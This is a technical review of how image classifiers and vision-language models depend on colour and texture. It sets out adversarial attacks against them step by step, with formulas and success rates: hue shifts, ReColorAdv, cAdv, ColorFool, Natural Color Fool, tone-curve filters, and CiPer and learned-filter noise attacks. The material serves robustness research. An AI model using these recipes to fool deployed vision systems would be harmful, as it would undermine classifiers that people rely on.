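ViT is a transformer, a newer design than the convolutional network, and CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions. Local shape mattered most to every network, and colour mattered least. But the photographs were easy, since most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently.

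Other greyscale tests give different results for how much networks need colour. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), three networks lost 4.8% of accuracy on average, and people lost a statistically insignificant 1.9%. In *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), the error rate of VGG-M, an older network, rose from 27.5% to 51.1% on a subset of ImageNet. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) reports very small changes for 76 networks, but only after excluding 12 that scored below 50% on grey images with reduced contrast.

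The choice of categories probably explains part of the disagreement. Colour is rarely needed to tell a bird from a boat, but it is often needed to tell two species of finch apart, and the full ImageNet list has many such pairs.

### Missing colour and wrong colour

A hue shift can defeat even networks that cope with greyscale, because greyscale only removes the evidence from colour, whereas a hue shift can replace it with evidence for something else. Suppose that the lemon's shape puts "lemon" two points ahead of "balloon", and that its yellow colour adds one more. In greyscale the lead shrinks to two points and the answer stays right. If the lemon is turned turquoise, and turquoise counts three points towards "balloon", then "balloon" leads by one.

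Wrong colours also affect people, though less severely. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) describes experiments in which people named objects fastest in their usual colours, more slowly in greyscale, and slowest in wrong colours. Colour strongly affected the naming of natural objects such as fruit, but only slightly affected that of manufactured ones such as aeroplanes.

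Networks depend on colour because training rewards any cue that predicts the label. Lengyel and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They gave each digit from 0 to 9 a typical hue and varied how far individual examples strayed from it. When the hues stayed close to typical, a network that could use colour did better than a version built to ignore hue. Once the standard deviation of the hues reached 48°, the version that ignored hue did better.

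The same pattern appears in photographs. Lengyel and colleagues trained ordinary networks on several collections, with and without colour jitter, which randomly alters the colours of the training pictures:

| Collection | Ordinary training: original colours | Ordinary training: average over hue shifts | With colour jitter: original colours | With colour jitter: average over hue shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
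| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3% | 47.0% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| ImageNet | 69.7% | 54.7% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5% | 55.6% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| Flowers-102 | 66.8% | 13.4% | 68.8% | 68.4% |

Accuracy drops most on flowers, as expected, since colour helps to distinguish the species. The drop on cars is more surprising, because most car models come in many colours. It suggests that the network learned the colours that happened to be common in the training photographs of each model.

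Training with colour jitter removed nearly all of the average loss in accuracy. On images with their original colours, it lowered accuracy by about two points for CIFAR-100 but raised it for cars and flowers. AugMix, which applies a mix of random distortions, helped much less, raising average accuracy on shifted flowers only from 13.4% to 16.0%. *Impact of Colour Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also found some benefit from AugMix, and little from making a network deeper.

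Average accuracy does not measure how well a network withstands a search for colour shifts that fool it. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 network on images with hues shifted across the whole colour wheel, but a search of 1,000 trials still lowered its accuracy from 89.9% to 69.1%. They cautioned that such training may not teach a network anything general about objects, and that the network would probably remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

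Colour matters more in medical and remote-sensing images than in everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues found that converting images to greyscale substantially reduced performance on most of the medical collections they tried, where a diagnosis can depend on a stain or the tint of a skin lesion. A network cannot simply learn to ignore hue in these medical images, because doctors need it too. Performance also fell clearly on aerial and satellite images.

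### Recent vision and vision-language models

Models trained on far more data still do worse on pictures that lack the usual colours. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of CLIP scored 55.3% on ImageNet but 31.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of colourless line drawings. The drawings also lack the texture and shading of photographs, so the missing colour may explain only part of the drop.

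*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent test of hue shifts. It tested 32 vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It shifted the hue of 493 photographs by 90°, 180° or 270° in the whole picture, in the object the question was about, or in the largest unrelated area. The questions did not depend on colour, and human reviewers removed edits that looked unnatural or barely changed anything. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly for the original and every recoloured version.

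The scores ranged from 38.7% for a small open model to 86.2% for InternVL2.5-78B, one of the largest. GPT-4o scored only 46.2%, but 69.9% when prompted to reason step by step. Larger models generally scored higher.

The scoring rule makes these numbers overstate the effect of colour. A model with a 95% chance of answering each of ten versions correctly, independently of colour, would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Liang and colleagues also count a wrong answer on the original photograph as a robustness failure, so the scores mix ordinary errors with those caused by the new colours. However, three fixed shifts are a much weaker test than a search over the whole colour wheel, which makes models look more robust.

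Vision-language models can also make the reverse mistake, in which the expected colour overrides the one in the picture. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models scored around 30% on a task about object colours in pictures with anomalous colours. The paper attributes this to prior expectations, or to a failure to attach the right colour to the right object, rather than to poor basic perception.

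Colour changes can raise or lower a model's accuracy. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025), GPT-4o counted shapes more accurately when they were given random colours, possibly because the shapes were easier to tell apart, while Qwen2.5 72B did substantially worse.

Some robustness tests still leave out hue. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how CLIP and DINOv2, another widely used vision model, respond to nine common changes to an image. These include brightness, contrast, fog, frost and several kinds of blur, but not hue.

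## How do later attacks keep the changed colours plausible?

A uniform hue shift moves every colour in a photograph by the same angle. A shift of 120° turns a red apple green, which is plausible, but it also turns a pale blue sky pink. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, complained that earlier colour attacks produced green skies and purple fields of grass. Bhattad and colleagues also found the shifted images unrealistic. When they chose the wrong label in advance, the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time on ImageNet, where a classifier has 999 wrong labels and the attacker can vary only two numbers.

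Later attacks can make a far wider range of changes, so they need another way to rule out absurd ones. The first limits were based on how people perceive colour, and later ones on the colours of real objects.

### Lab and LUV

Most of these attacks work in the colour spaces CIELAB or CIELUV, usually shortened to Lab and LUV. Both describe a colour by its lightness L, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and two colour coordinates. In Lab, a runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The LUV coordinates, u and v, are similar but use different formulas.

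L follows perceived brightness much better than the value in HSV does. For example, pure yellow has an L of 97 and pure blue an L of 32. An attack that holds L fixed could still turn the lemon's peel purple, but the purple would be paler than the one a hue shift produces.

Straight-line distance in either space also roughly matches how different two colours look, unlike distance in RGB. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) builds its pixel noise in Lab for that reason.

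### Limits on how far a colour may move

Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, applies one function f to every pixel, replacing its colour c with f(c). Pixels that start with the same colour therefore end with the same colour, which helps preserve outlines and shading. The uniform hue shift is a special case in which f(h, s, v) = (h + δ_H, s + δ_S, v).

In LUV, the attack defines f on a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 colours and interpolates between the eight nearest grid points for any other colour. Two limits apply:

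- **Distance.** L may change by at most 6 units. The limit for u and v is 12 units according to the paper's scaling formula, although its text gives 3.
- **Smoothness.** A penalty grows when neighbouring colours on the grid move in different directions. If green becomes lighter, yellow-green should too.

Within these limits, the lemon's peel could become slightly greener but never turquoise.

The white-box search follows the classifier's gradients for 300 steps to shrink the correct label's lead while keeping the smoothness penalty low. On CIFAR-10, it cut a ResNet-32's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. An RGB version cut accuracy to 5.9% and left bright green patches in an example picture.

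However, ReColorAdv does not depend on hue. Laidlaw and Feizi trained another network that converts every picture to greyscale, and the attack still cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%. Since that network uses no colour information, the attack must have worked by slightly changing lightness. Lightness changes may also explain much of its success on ordinary networks.

The distance limit did not guarantee natural colours either. With a finer grid along the lightness axis, the attack sometimes made the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. Laidlaw and Feizi used a coarser grid to make the attack change light and dark parts similarly. They evaluated the results with LPIPS, a distance between two images that is computed from a neural network's features and correlates with human judgements of similarity, but did not ask people to judge the images.

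Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, relied instead on the fact that people see fine detail better in brightness than in colour. In their attack, each pixel keeps its own brightness but takes its colour from a nearby point in the same photograph. The palette hardly changes, but colours spill slightly over the edges of objects. The attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.1% of the more colourful CIFAR-10 pictures, and on 88.8% when colour shifts were limited to less than one pixel in each direction.

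They also showed people an original photograph beside a second image and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "the same" for 77.5% of the attacked images and 87.0% of the unaltered copies. The test used only ten photographs, and its counts are inconsistent, since 77 people giving 30 answers each would make 2,310 answers, but the paper reports 1,860.

For ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and Feizi assumed that people notice changes in lightness less than changes in colour, which is nearly the opposite of what Aydin and colleagues assumed. Both assumptions can be right, because Aydin and colleagues move colour across fine edges, where the eye resolves it poorly, while ReColorAdv tints whole areas, where a change of hue is easier to notice.

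### An optimised photo filter

Photographers already have a tool for changing colours smoothly, the tone curve found in programs such as Photoshop. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, turned it into an attack. They divide the range of pixel values, from 0 to 1, into K equal pieces and give each piece a weight θ. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. A value x in the k-th piece becomes

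F(x) = θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − (k − 1)) θₖ.

If K is 4 and every weight is 0.25, the colours don't change. With weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, a value of 0.3 falls in the second piece and becomes 0.1 + (1.2 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.18. The curve maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so black and white stay the same. It never slopes downwards, so it cannot reverse the order of light and dark within a colour channel.

The attack divides the colour curve into 64 pieces and takes up to 500 gradient steps. It minimises the correct label's lead plus a penalty, λ Σ(θᵢ − 1/K)², which keeps the curve close to a straight line. On 1,000 photographs in the ImageNet categories, it fooled Inception-v3 93.2% of the time.

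Anyone could reproduce the finished edit with ordinary photo software, but ordinary edits fool classifiers much less often. *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) reports that two popular Instagram filters lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%. Optimising the colour curve to fool the classifier, while steering it towards the same two styles, lowered accuracy to 8.7% and 8.5%, so the optimisation caused nearly all of the drop.

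### Limits that depend on the object

A tone curve applies the same change to every object, so a curve that leaves a car looking plausible may turn its driver's skin green. People accept almost any colour on a car or an umbrella, but few on skin or grass. Two attacks try to account for this.

Bhattad and colleagues' cAdv discards a photograph's colours and recolours it with a network already trained to add natural colours to greyscale pictures. The network receives the photograph's lightness (the L channel), some colour hints, and a mask that marks where the hints apply. The attack adjusts the hints and the mask so that the network produces colours that fool the classifier.

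Bhattad and colleagues also use the colourisation network to choose which colours to preserve. For each pixel, the network predicts a spread of possible colours, which is narrow for a road (nearly always grey) and wide for an umbrella. They group the pixels into eight clusters by colour and find the k clusters with the narrowest average spread. They then give the network 50 hints from the original colours in those clusters, which makes it more likely to keep those colours. More hints make the result more faithful only up to a point, and with 500 the colours often became unrealistic again.

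With k = 4, the attack made a ResNet-50 assign the chosen wrong label to 99.8% of images from ten ImageNet categories. An earlier version, which altered the colourisation network itself, did no more than the uniform shift to prevent absurd colours. It turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, a kind of fish.

Even the more careful version produced colour patterns that are rare in real photographs. Most colour changes in a photograph occur at edges, where lightness changes too, but cAdv produced blobs of colour with no matching change in lightness. Bhattad and colleagues suggest that classifiers may fail on these blobs because the training data contained none. A picture can therefore have a believable colour at every point but an unusual arrangement of colours.

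ColorFool, by Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, in *ColorFool*, uses explicit rules instead. A segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a type of object or surface, divides the photograph into regions. The attack leaves L unchanged and adds one random shift in a and one in b to each region:

| Region | Permitted result |
|---|---|
| People | No change |
| Vegetation | Green to yellow (a at or below 0, b at or above 0) |
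| Sky and water | Green to blue (a and b both at or below 0) |
| Everything else | Any colour |

ColorFool's search needs only the classifier's labels. It starts with small colour shifts and scales them up with each trial until the label changes. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled a ResNet-50 91.7% of the time and AlexNet, an older network, 99.5% of the time.

These rules are loose. The range for sky allows a strong green, since a can fall far below zero while b stays near zero. At full strength, however, the same rule forbids a red sunset. A lemon falls outside the protected categories, so the attack may turn it turquoise, as the uniform shift did. Zhao and colleagues found that unrealistic colours in ColorFool's images usually appeared on objects without a specific limit. They also saw artefacts where the segmentation network had outlined a region wrongly.

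Shamsabadi and colleagues measured image quality with NIMA, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph. On ImageNet pictures made to fool ResNet-50, ColorFool scored 5.24, slightly above the 5.23 of the unaltered photographs. A version without the rules for people, vegetation, sky and water also scored 5.24, although Shamsabadi and colleagues call its colours unrealistic. NIMA may measure how attractive a picture is, but these scores are no evidence that it can detect an impossible colour.

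*RetouchUAA* (2023) divides the image into soft-edged areas and optimises a sequence of photo-retouching steps for each. It uses a separate style objective to keep the result natural.

### Colours borrowed from real photographs

In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected examples of natural colours instead of writing rules for them. They used ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. For each of 150 classes of object or surface, they sorted the examples into 20 groups by colour and kept one real example from each. This produced a library of 3,000 colour distributions, which record how much of each colour an object contains.

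To recolour a photograph, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Segment the photograph and pick a random distribution from the library for every class in it.
2. Mix these distributions in proportion to the area each class covers.
3. Compute the mean μ_H and covariance Σ_H of the mixture in Lab, and the mean μ and covariance Σ of the original photograph.
4. Find a 3 × 3 matrix T for which T Σ Tᵀ = Σ_H, and replace every pixel x with T(x − μ) + μ_H.
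5. Repeat for 50 random mixtures and keep the one that best fools a surrogate model.
6. Adjust the entries of T by up to 0.2 each, following the surrogate's gradients for 15 steps.

The attack runs the whole procedure ten times and keeps the best result. When ResNet-18 was both surrogate and victim, the attack fooled it on 92.9% of 1,000 photographs.

A uniform hue shift only has to leave the object recognisable. Natural Color Fool also makes the colours more plausible by drawing them from a distribution of real ones. It chooses them separately for each semantic class, though, so the combination can be implausible even when each class has typical colours. For example, it might give the sky colours from an overcast morning and a wall colours from a sunny evening, whereas in a real scene the same light would usually tint both.

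Even the separate regions may not receive typical colours, because the attack matches the mean and covariance of the whole picture and recolours everything with a single matrix, T. Suppose a yellow fruit and a brown table cover equal areas, and the library assigns each the other's colours. The overall mean and covariance stay the same, so T changes nothing and the fruit stays yellow instead of turning brown. For other mixtures, the regions end up with colours somewhere between their original ones and those the library assigned. The final adjustment of T then changes the colours again without using the library.

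Natural Color Fool (NCF) is the attack that moved photographs away from the ImageNet validation set in the Fréchet comparison by Collins and colleagues. That result is consistent with this weakness but does not prove it.

The library contributes much of the attack's strength. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Natural Color Fool fooled ResNet-18 on 57.7% of images when it used all 150 classes in the library, but on 24.6% when it could only adjust the original colours. As with hue shifts, though, most of the added error comes from trying many recolourings. One random recolouring from the library raised Inception-v3's error rate only from 19.2% to 27.3%, while choosing the best of 50 raised it to 51.6% and the full procedure raised it to 83.8%.

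### Freedom to recolour against plausibility

Tighter limits should make an attack look better but work less well. The clearest evidence comes from cAdv, because Bhattad and colleagues varied only the number of clusters, k. They showed workers a real and an altered image for three seconds and asked which was realistic. A score of 50% would mean that people could not tell them apart. When k rose from 1 to 8, the share of workers' choices that went to the altered image rose from 42.7% to 47.6%, but the share of images that still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression fell from 52.3% to 38.2%.

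ColorFool's rules reduced its success rate much less. Images made against a ResNet-50 also fooled a ResNet-18 34.8% of the time with the rules and 36.2% without them. Images made with the uniform hue shift did so 54.0% of the time. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this advantage to large colour changes across the whole image, including regions where people are sensitive to colour. That cannot fully explain it, because ColorFool without its rules also recolours those regions. The uniform shift may also do better because it can alter perceived brightness, which ColorFool holds fixed, or because it draws from the whole colour wheel on the first trial, whereas ColorFool starts with small changes.

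Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks gave up too much freedom to keep their images natural. They compared six attacks, making every image against ResNet-18 and then showing it to other models. DeiT-S is a transformer, and the other three are convolutional networks:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 11.4% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform hue and saturation shift | 93.4% | 46.9% | 37.0% | 22.2% |
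| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 39.9% | 38.1% | 17.3% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 30.4% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial Color Enhancement | 99.4% | 26.0% | 18.3% | 9.1% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 72.1% | 66.7% | 32.8% |

The first row shows errors on unaltered photographs, so part of every success rate comes from mistakes the networks make without any attack. Natural Color Fool transfers much better than the other attacks to the two other convolutional networks, but only slightly better than cAdv to DeiT-S.

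Natural Color Fool's advantage comes partly from how it selects its final image, as well as from its wider choice of colours. It keeps the most damaging of many candidates, which should make its images more likely to fool a different model. The uniform shift and ColorFool stop as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake, so their images may be only just past the point where the label changes. A fair test of the colour library would give every attack the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule.

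Success rates from different papers are even harder to compare. ReColorAdv images made against Inception-v3 fooled VGG-19 3.4% of the time in the first paper by Zhao and colleagues, 37.0% in their second, and 19.9% in experiments by Yuan and colleagues. All three experiments used 1,000 photographs from the same ImageNet-compatible collection. Zhao and colleagues set ReColorAdv to make larger changes in their second paper, and in their first they counted only photographs to which both models had originally given the same label.

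Zhao and colleagues' second paper has the best direct comparison of plausibility, because they first tuned four attacks to transfer about equally well. They then showed 262 workers an original photograph above two attacked versions and asked which version was more acceptable for sharing on social media. The filter in this test was a revised one, with fixed bounds on its weights instead of a penalty. Over 222 photographs, the workers preferred:

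- cAdv to ReColorAdv in 55.7% of choices
- cAdv to the filter in 68.0%
- ReColorAdv to the filter in 67.1%
- the filter to ColorFool in 60.1%.

The filter's inventors ran the study, and their method came third. ColorFool came last despite its rules for particular objects, while ReColorAdv, which has no information about objects, did nearly as well as cAdv. Tight limits on every colour seem to have helped more than loose limits on a few kinds of region. However, the workers chose the more acceptable image in each pair, and both could have looked false.

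That study did not include the uniform shift or Natural Color Fool. Yuan and colleagues tested naturalness only with NIMA, using one version trained for technical quality and one for aesthetics. On technical quality, unaltered photographs scored 5.033, Natural Color Fool 4.939 and the uniform shift 4.924. The last two differ by only 0.015, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the uniform shift as prone to global colour distortion. These scores therefore give little support to the claim that borrowed colours look natural. Independent researchers later tested with human participants whether images from cAdv and Natural Color Fool look natural.

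## How can noise extracted from a photograph be used against a classifier?

The third lemon picture kept its colours and changed only in its grain. *Noise Is Inside Me!* (Agarwal, Vatsa and colleagues, 2020) proposed an attack of this kind, called Camera Inspired Perturbations (CiPer). It passes a photograph through an image filter, treats whatever the filter removes as noise from the camera or its surroundings, and adds that residue to the photograph or subtracts it. The pattern comes from the photograph alone, so the attacker does not need the classifier's gradients. However, the residue is probably not mostly camera noise, because camera noise is usually much weaker than the detail in the scene.

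### Where a camera adds noise

Light from the lemon first passes through the lens, which blurs it slightly and lets less light reach the corners of the picture. Many cameras have a thin filter behind the lens that blurs the light a little further, because detail finer than the pixel grid would otherwise show up as false stripes. Both parts limit how sharp an edge can be, but neither produces noise.

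The colour filter array, a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters, sits just in front of the sensor, so each pixel measures only one colour. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, attribute random noise at the sensor to heat in the electronics and to the light itself. Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies. A pixel that should receive 100 photons will typically be off by about 10, or 10%, while one that should receive 10,000 will be off by about 100, or 1%, so dim scenes look grainier. Phones have small sensors that collect little light, so they have to amplify the signal, and the noise with it.

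Fixed pattern noise also arises at the sensor, but it stays much the same between photographs. Some pixels give a small reading in complete darkness, and some respond more strongly than their neighbours to the same light. A pixel that responds 1% too strongly reads 101 instead of 100, and 202 instead of 200. Forensic investigators call this uneven response photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU, and use it as a fingerprint to match a photograph to a camera.

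The image signal processor then turns the raw readings into a finished picture. According to *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), a conventional processor repairs defective pixels, interpolates the missing colours, reduces noise, sets the white balance, corrects the colours and applies gamma correction, in approximately that order.

Interpolation uses neighbouring pixels to estimate the two colours that each pixel did not measure, so an error in one pixel spreads to others. If a missing green value is the average of four neighbours, and one of them reads 8 too high, the estimate is 2 too high. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) notes that noise in the raw readings is unrelated from pixel to pixel, and that after interpolation each colour channel has its own relationship between brightness and noise. Interpolation can also leave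 false colours along sharp edges.

White balance multiplies each colour channel so that white paper looks white, and it multiplies the noise by the same factor. Gamma correction stretches the dark tones, so it enlarges noise most there. With a typical curve, which raises each value to the power 1/2.2, an error of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 2.7 steps on the 0 to 255 output scale where the true value is 0.01, but only 0.3 steps where it is 0.5. Many cameras also sharpen the picture, which can leave halos around objects, and JPEG compression can leave visible blocks.

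### The attack and its results

Write I for the photograph and F(I) for its filtered version. The residue is

N = I − F(I),

and the attacked image P is either

P = I + φN (CiPer-P) or P = I − φN (CiPer-S),

where φ sets the strength. The filters include a plain average, which replaces each pixel with the mean of a small window around it, and an "integral" filter. The results for these two are identical in one of the paper's tables. That would make sense if they are the same calculation, since an integral image is a table of running sums that programmers use to compute such averages quickly.

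Agarwal and colleagues tested the attack on five image collections and five networks, and accuracy fell on every network. The abstract says that VGG-16 lost "more than 33%" on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet pictures in 200 categories, which could mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. The difference is large:

| Network and images | Clean accuracy | Reported fall | Accuracy left, if in points | Accuracy left, if relative |
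|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 (integral filter) | 74.8% | 23.3 | 51.5% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 19.9 | 64.3% | 67.4% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 47.2% | More than 33 | Below 14.2% | Below 31.6% |

Percentage points are the more likely reading. In *The Role of 'Sign' and 'Direction' of Gradient* (2020), Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa, three of the same researchers, describe a fall from 87.63% to 0.92% as an "86.71% drop", which is the difference in percentage points.

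On that reading, CiPer removed about 31% of VGG-16's correct answers on CIFAR-10 and at least 70% on Tiny ImageNet. It is much weaker on CIFAR-10 than the uniform colour shift, which reduced a different VGG16's accuracy to 5.7%. However, the colour-shift attack could try many recolourings of each picture, while CiPer varies only the strength of one pattern.

The abstract calls the attack "model-agnostic", and the residue N is the same for every classifier, but the best strength, φ, depends on the classifier. The attack searches over values of φ, and the attacker can find out which one works only by testing the results on a model. Using one fixed value for every picture would avoid querying the model, but would probably fool the model less often.

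Agarwal and colleagues used the same construction for the NI+ and NI− images in their 2022 detection study, with Gaussian, Laplacian and integral filters. They cite the gradient paper by Agarwal and colleagues for the method, but that paper does not extract noise with filters, so they probably meant to cite CiPer. They made 3,000 images of each type. They name a network for the colour attack and the optimised noise, but none for NI+ and NI−, so some of those images may not fool a classifier. If the filters worked only as well as the integral filter did on CIFAR-10, a classifier would still label about half of them correctly.

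### The residue is mostly edges

Substituting N = I − F(I) into the formula for subtraction gives

I − φN = (1 − φ)I + φF(I).

For φ between 0 and 1, this is a blend of the photograph and its filtered version. If F smooths the image, the blend is a blurred photograph. Adding the noise instead gives (1 + φ)I − φF(I), which exaggerates the difference between the photograph and its blurred copy. Photo-editing programs include this operation as a sharpening tool called "unsharp mask".

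Take a row of six pixels from the boundary between a dark table and a bright lemon, and let F replace each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. (At either end of the row, the missing neighbour has the same value as the last pixel.) With φ = 0.5, the attack gives:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, I | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
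| Filtered, F(I) | 10 | 10 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50 | 50 |
| Residue, N | 0 | 0 | −13.3 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtraction, I − 0.5N | 10 | 10 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition, I + 0.5N | 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 56.7 | 50 | 50 |

The original row contains no noise, but its residue is large and lies entirely at the edge. Subtraction reduces the jump between pixels 3 and 4 from 40 to 26.7, and addition increases it to 53.3. If noise raises pixel 2 from 10 to 13, the residue there is only 2, compared with 13 or 14 on either side of the edge.

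The usual Laplacian filter outputs an edge map instead of a smoothed picture, so I − F(I) is a sharpened copy of the whole photograph. For a single row, the filter adds a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel itself, which turns the example row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 into 0, 0, 40, −40, 0, 0. The supposed noise is then 10, 10, −30, 90, 50, 50. Subtracting a tenth of it from the original row gives 9, 9, 13, 41, 45, 45, which is slightly darker overall and has a softer edge.

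Subtracting the residue N from the photograph is a simple way to check whether N is noise. If the filter removed only noise, subtracting N at full strength would leave a noise-free photograph, and a classifier should be at least as accurate on it as on the original. If accuracy falls, either the filter has removed something the classifier uses, or the resulting picture is unlike those the classifier was trained on.

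Forensic researchers know this problem well, because they extract noise with the same subtraction. *Camera Fingerprint Extraction via Spatial Domain Averaged Frames* (2019) writes the residue as

W = I₀K + ψ + ξ,

where I₀ is the noise-free image, K is the sensor's PRNU pattern and ψ is random noise. The last term, ξ, is "content noise", the part of the scene that an imperfect filter fails to keep out of the residue. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) describes earlier work that treats PRNU as a weak signal and scene details as probably much stronger.

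Investigators therefore combine the residues of many photographs from one camera. The scenes differ, so their edges tend to cancel, while the sensor's pattern stays in place. Averaging 100 unrelated scenes cuts the leftover scene content to roughly a tenth. The filter also affects how much of the scene remains. According to *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024), researchers originally chose a wavelet filter because it gave the best results, probably by suppressing the scene, especially its edges, more effectively. CiPer takes its residue from a single photograph, often with a plain averaging filter, which keeps far more of the scene.

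The camera explanation is even weaker for the test images, because CIFAR-10 consists of shrunken pictures from the web. Reducing a picture from 320 pixels across to 32 averages about 100 original pixels into each new one, which cuts independent noise to about a tenth. The real reduction is smaller, because interpolation and compression make neighbouring errors similar. The outline of a frog survives the shrinking, so it makes up even more of the residue.

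Agarwal and colleagues partly acknowledge that the CiPer residue contains edges. A direct test would be to replace the residue with real grain of the same overall strength, taken from a photograph of a plain grey card. Real grain may well cause some errors, since a classifier's label can change between unaltered frames of a motionless object, but those errors would not show that the residue is grain.

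Blur explains the results of subtraction reasonably well. *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that trained networks did not generalise to CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet pictures reduced to their fine detail or to their coarse structure, though training on randomly filtered pictures helped. Small pictures are also easy to damage with a small filter, since a three-pixel window spans 9% of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture but about 1% of a picture 224 pixels wide. Agarwal and colleagues write that the NI attacks change an image's frequency features, as blurring and sharpening do, and suggest this is one reason detectors trained on such images spot them so easily.

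The CiPer paper also tests the attack against several defences. One common type smooths every picture before classifying it, and the row of pixels illustrates the limits of this approach. Applying the three-pixel average to the sharpened row gives 23.3 and 36.7 on the two sides of the edge, the same values as for the original row. Smoothing removes the extra sharpness at the edge, but the classifier then receives a blurred picture, as it does in the subtraction attack.

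A CiPer image can still be a semantic adversary. People recognise a slightly blurred or sharpened lemon, and either version could pass for an ordinary photograph, since cameras often miss focus and sharpen pictures. "Camera inspired" would be a fair name for both effects, but they come from focus and processing more than from sensor noise.

### Attacks built from simple filters

The simplest attack in Warnecke and Rieck's *Almost for Free* (2026) computes an edge map with the Sobel filter, which measures how quickly brightness changes across and down the picture, and adds a multiple of the map to the photograph or subtracts it. The attack builds on evidence that pictures of what a classifier responds to often resemble edge maps, and that under some conditions these pictures are equivalent to the classifier's gradients. The gradient paper by Agarwal and colleagues had similarly observed that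 handwritten digits remain readable in a picture of the gradient alone. If edges roughly follow the gradient, an attacker can approximate a gradient attack without access to the model.

Subtracting the edges worked slightly better than adding them. To see whether edges mattered, Warnecke and Rieck compared the attack with random noise of the same overall strength. The noise did more damage to VGG-13, equal damage to ResNet-50 and slightly less to Inception-v3, so edges had no clear advantage. However, they subtracted only the noise's absolute values, to match an edge map that is never negative, so the noise darkened every pixel, unlike ordinary grain. Uniform darkening of the picture accounts for nearly two thirds of the noise's squared size.

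The stronger attack learns the filter and changes a photograph x to x + x∗k. Here k is a small grid of weights for each colour channel, and ∗ means sliding the grid across the photograph and taking a weighted sum at each position. The attacker adjusts the weights to raise the classifier's error on a set of training photographs, with a penalty on large weights. Learning the weights requires full access to a model. Afterwards, applying the filter once to a photograph produces an attack image.

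They compared the filters at a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 25.5 steps per pixel value. The success rate is the share of 5,000 photographs whose label changed:

| Filter size | Training photographs | VGG-13 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100 | 56% | 18% | 10% |
| 3 × 3 | 3,000 | 80% | 51% | 31% |
| 5 × 5 | 100 | 77% | 50% | 28% |
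| 5 × 5 | 3,000 | 94% | 68% | 48% |

For VGG-13, the comparable figure with the fixed edge filter was 27%. Changes of this size are often visible. Warnecke and Rieck noticed spots of blur at 20 decibels and judged the difference imperceptible only at 30 decibels, where the typical change is about 8 steps.

They describe CiPer as an attack that uses blur filters, and state that blurring cannot match their learned filters when both change the image by the same amount. This is to be expected, because CiPer with a 3 × 3 average is a special case of x + x∗k, where the middle weight of k is 8φ/9 and the other eight are −φ/9, with all the signs reversed for subtraction. A search over every 3 × 3 filter includes that one, so a successful search should find a filter at least as damaging.

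In one 3 × 3 filter that Warnecke and Rieck trained against ResNet-50, the middle weight for the first colour channel is −1 when the weights are rescaled to a maximum magnitude of 1. The four weights directly above, below and beside it are about 0.8, and the four corner weights are between −0.51 and −0.54.

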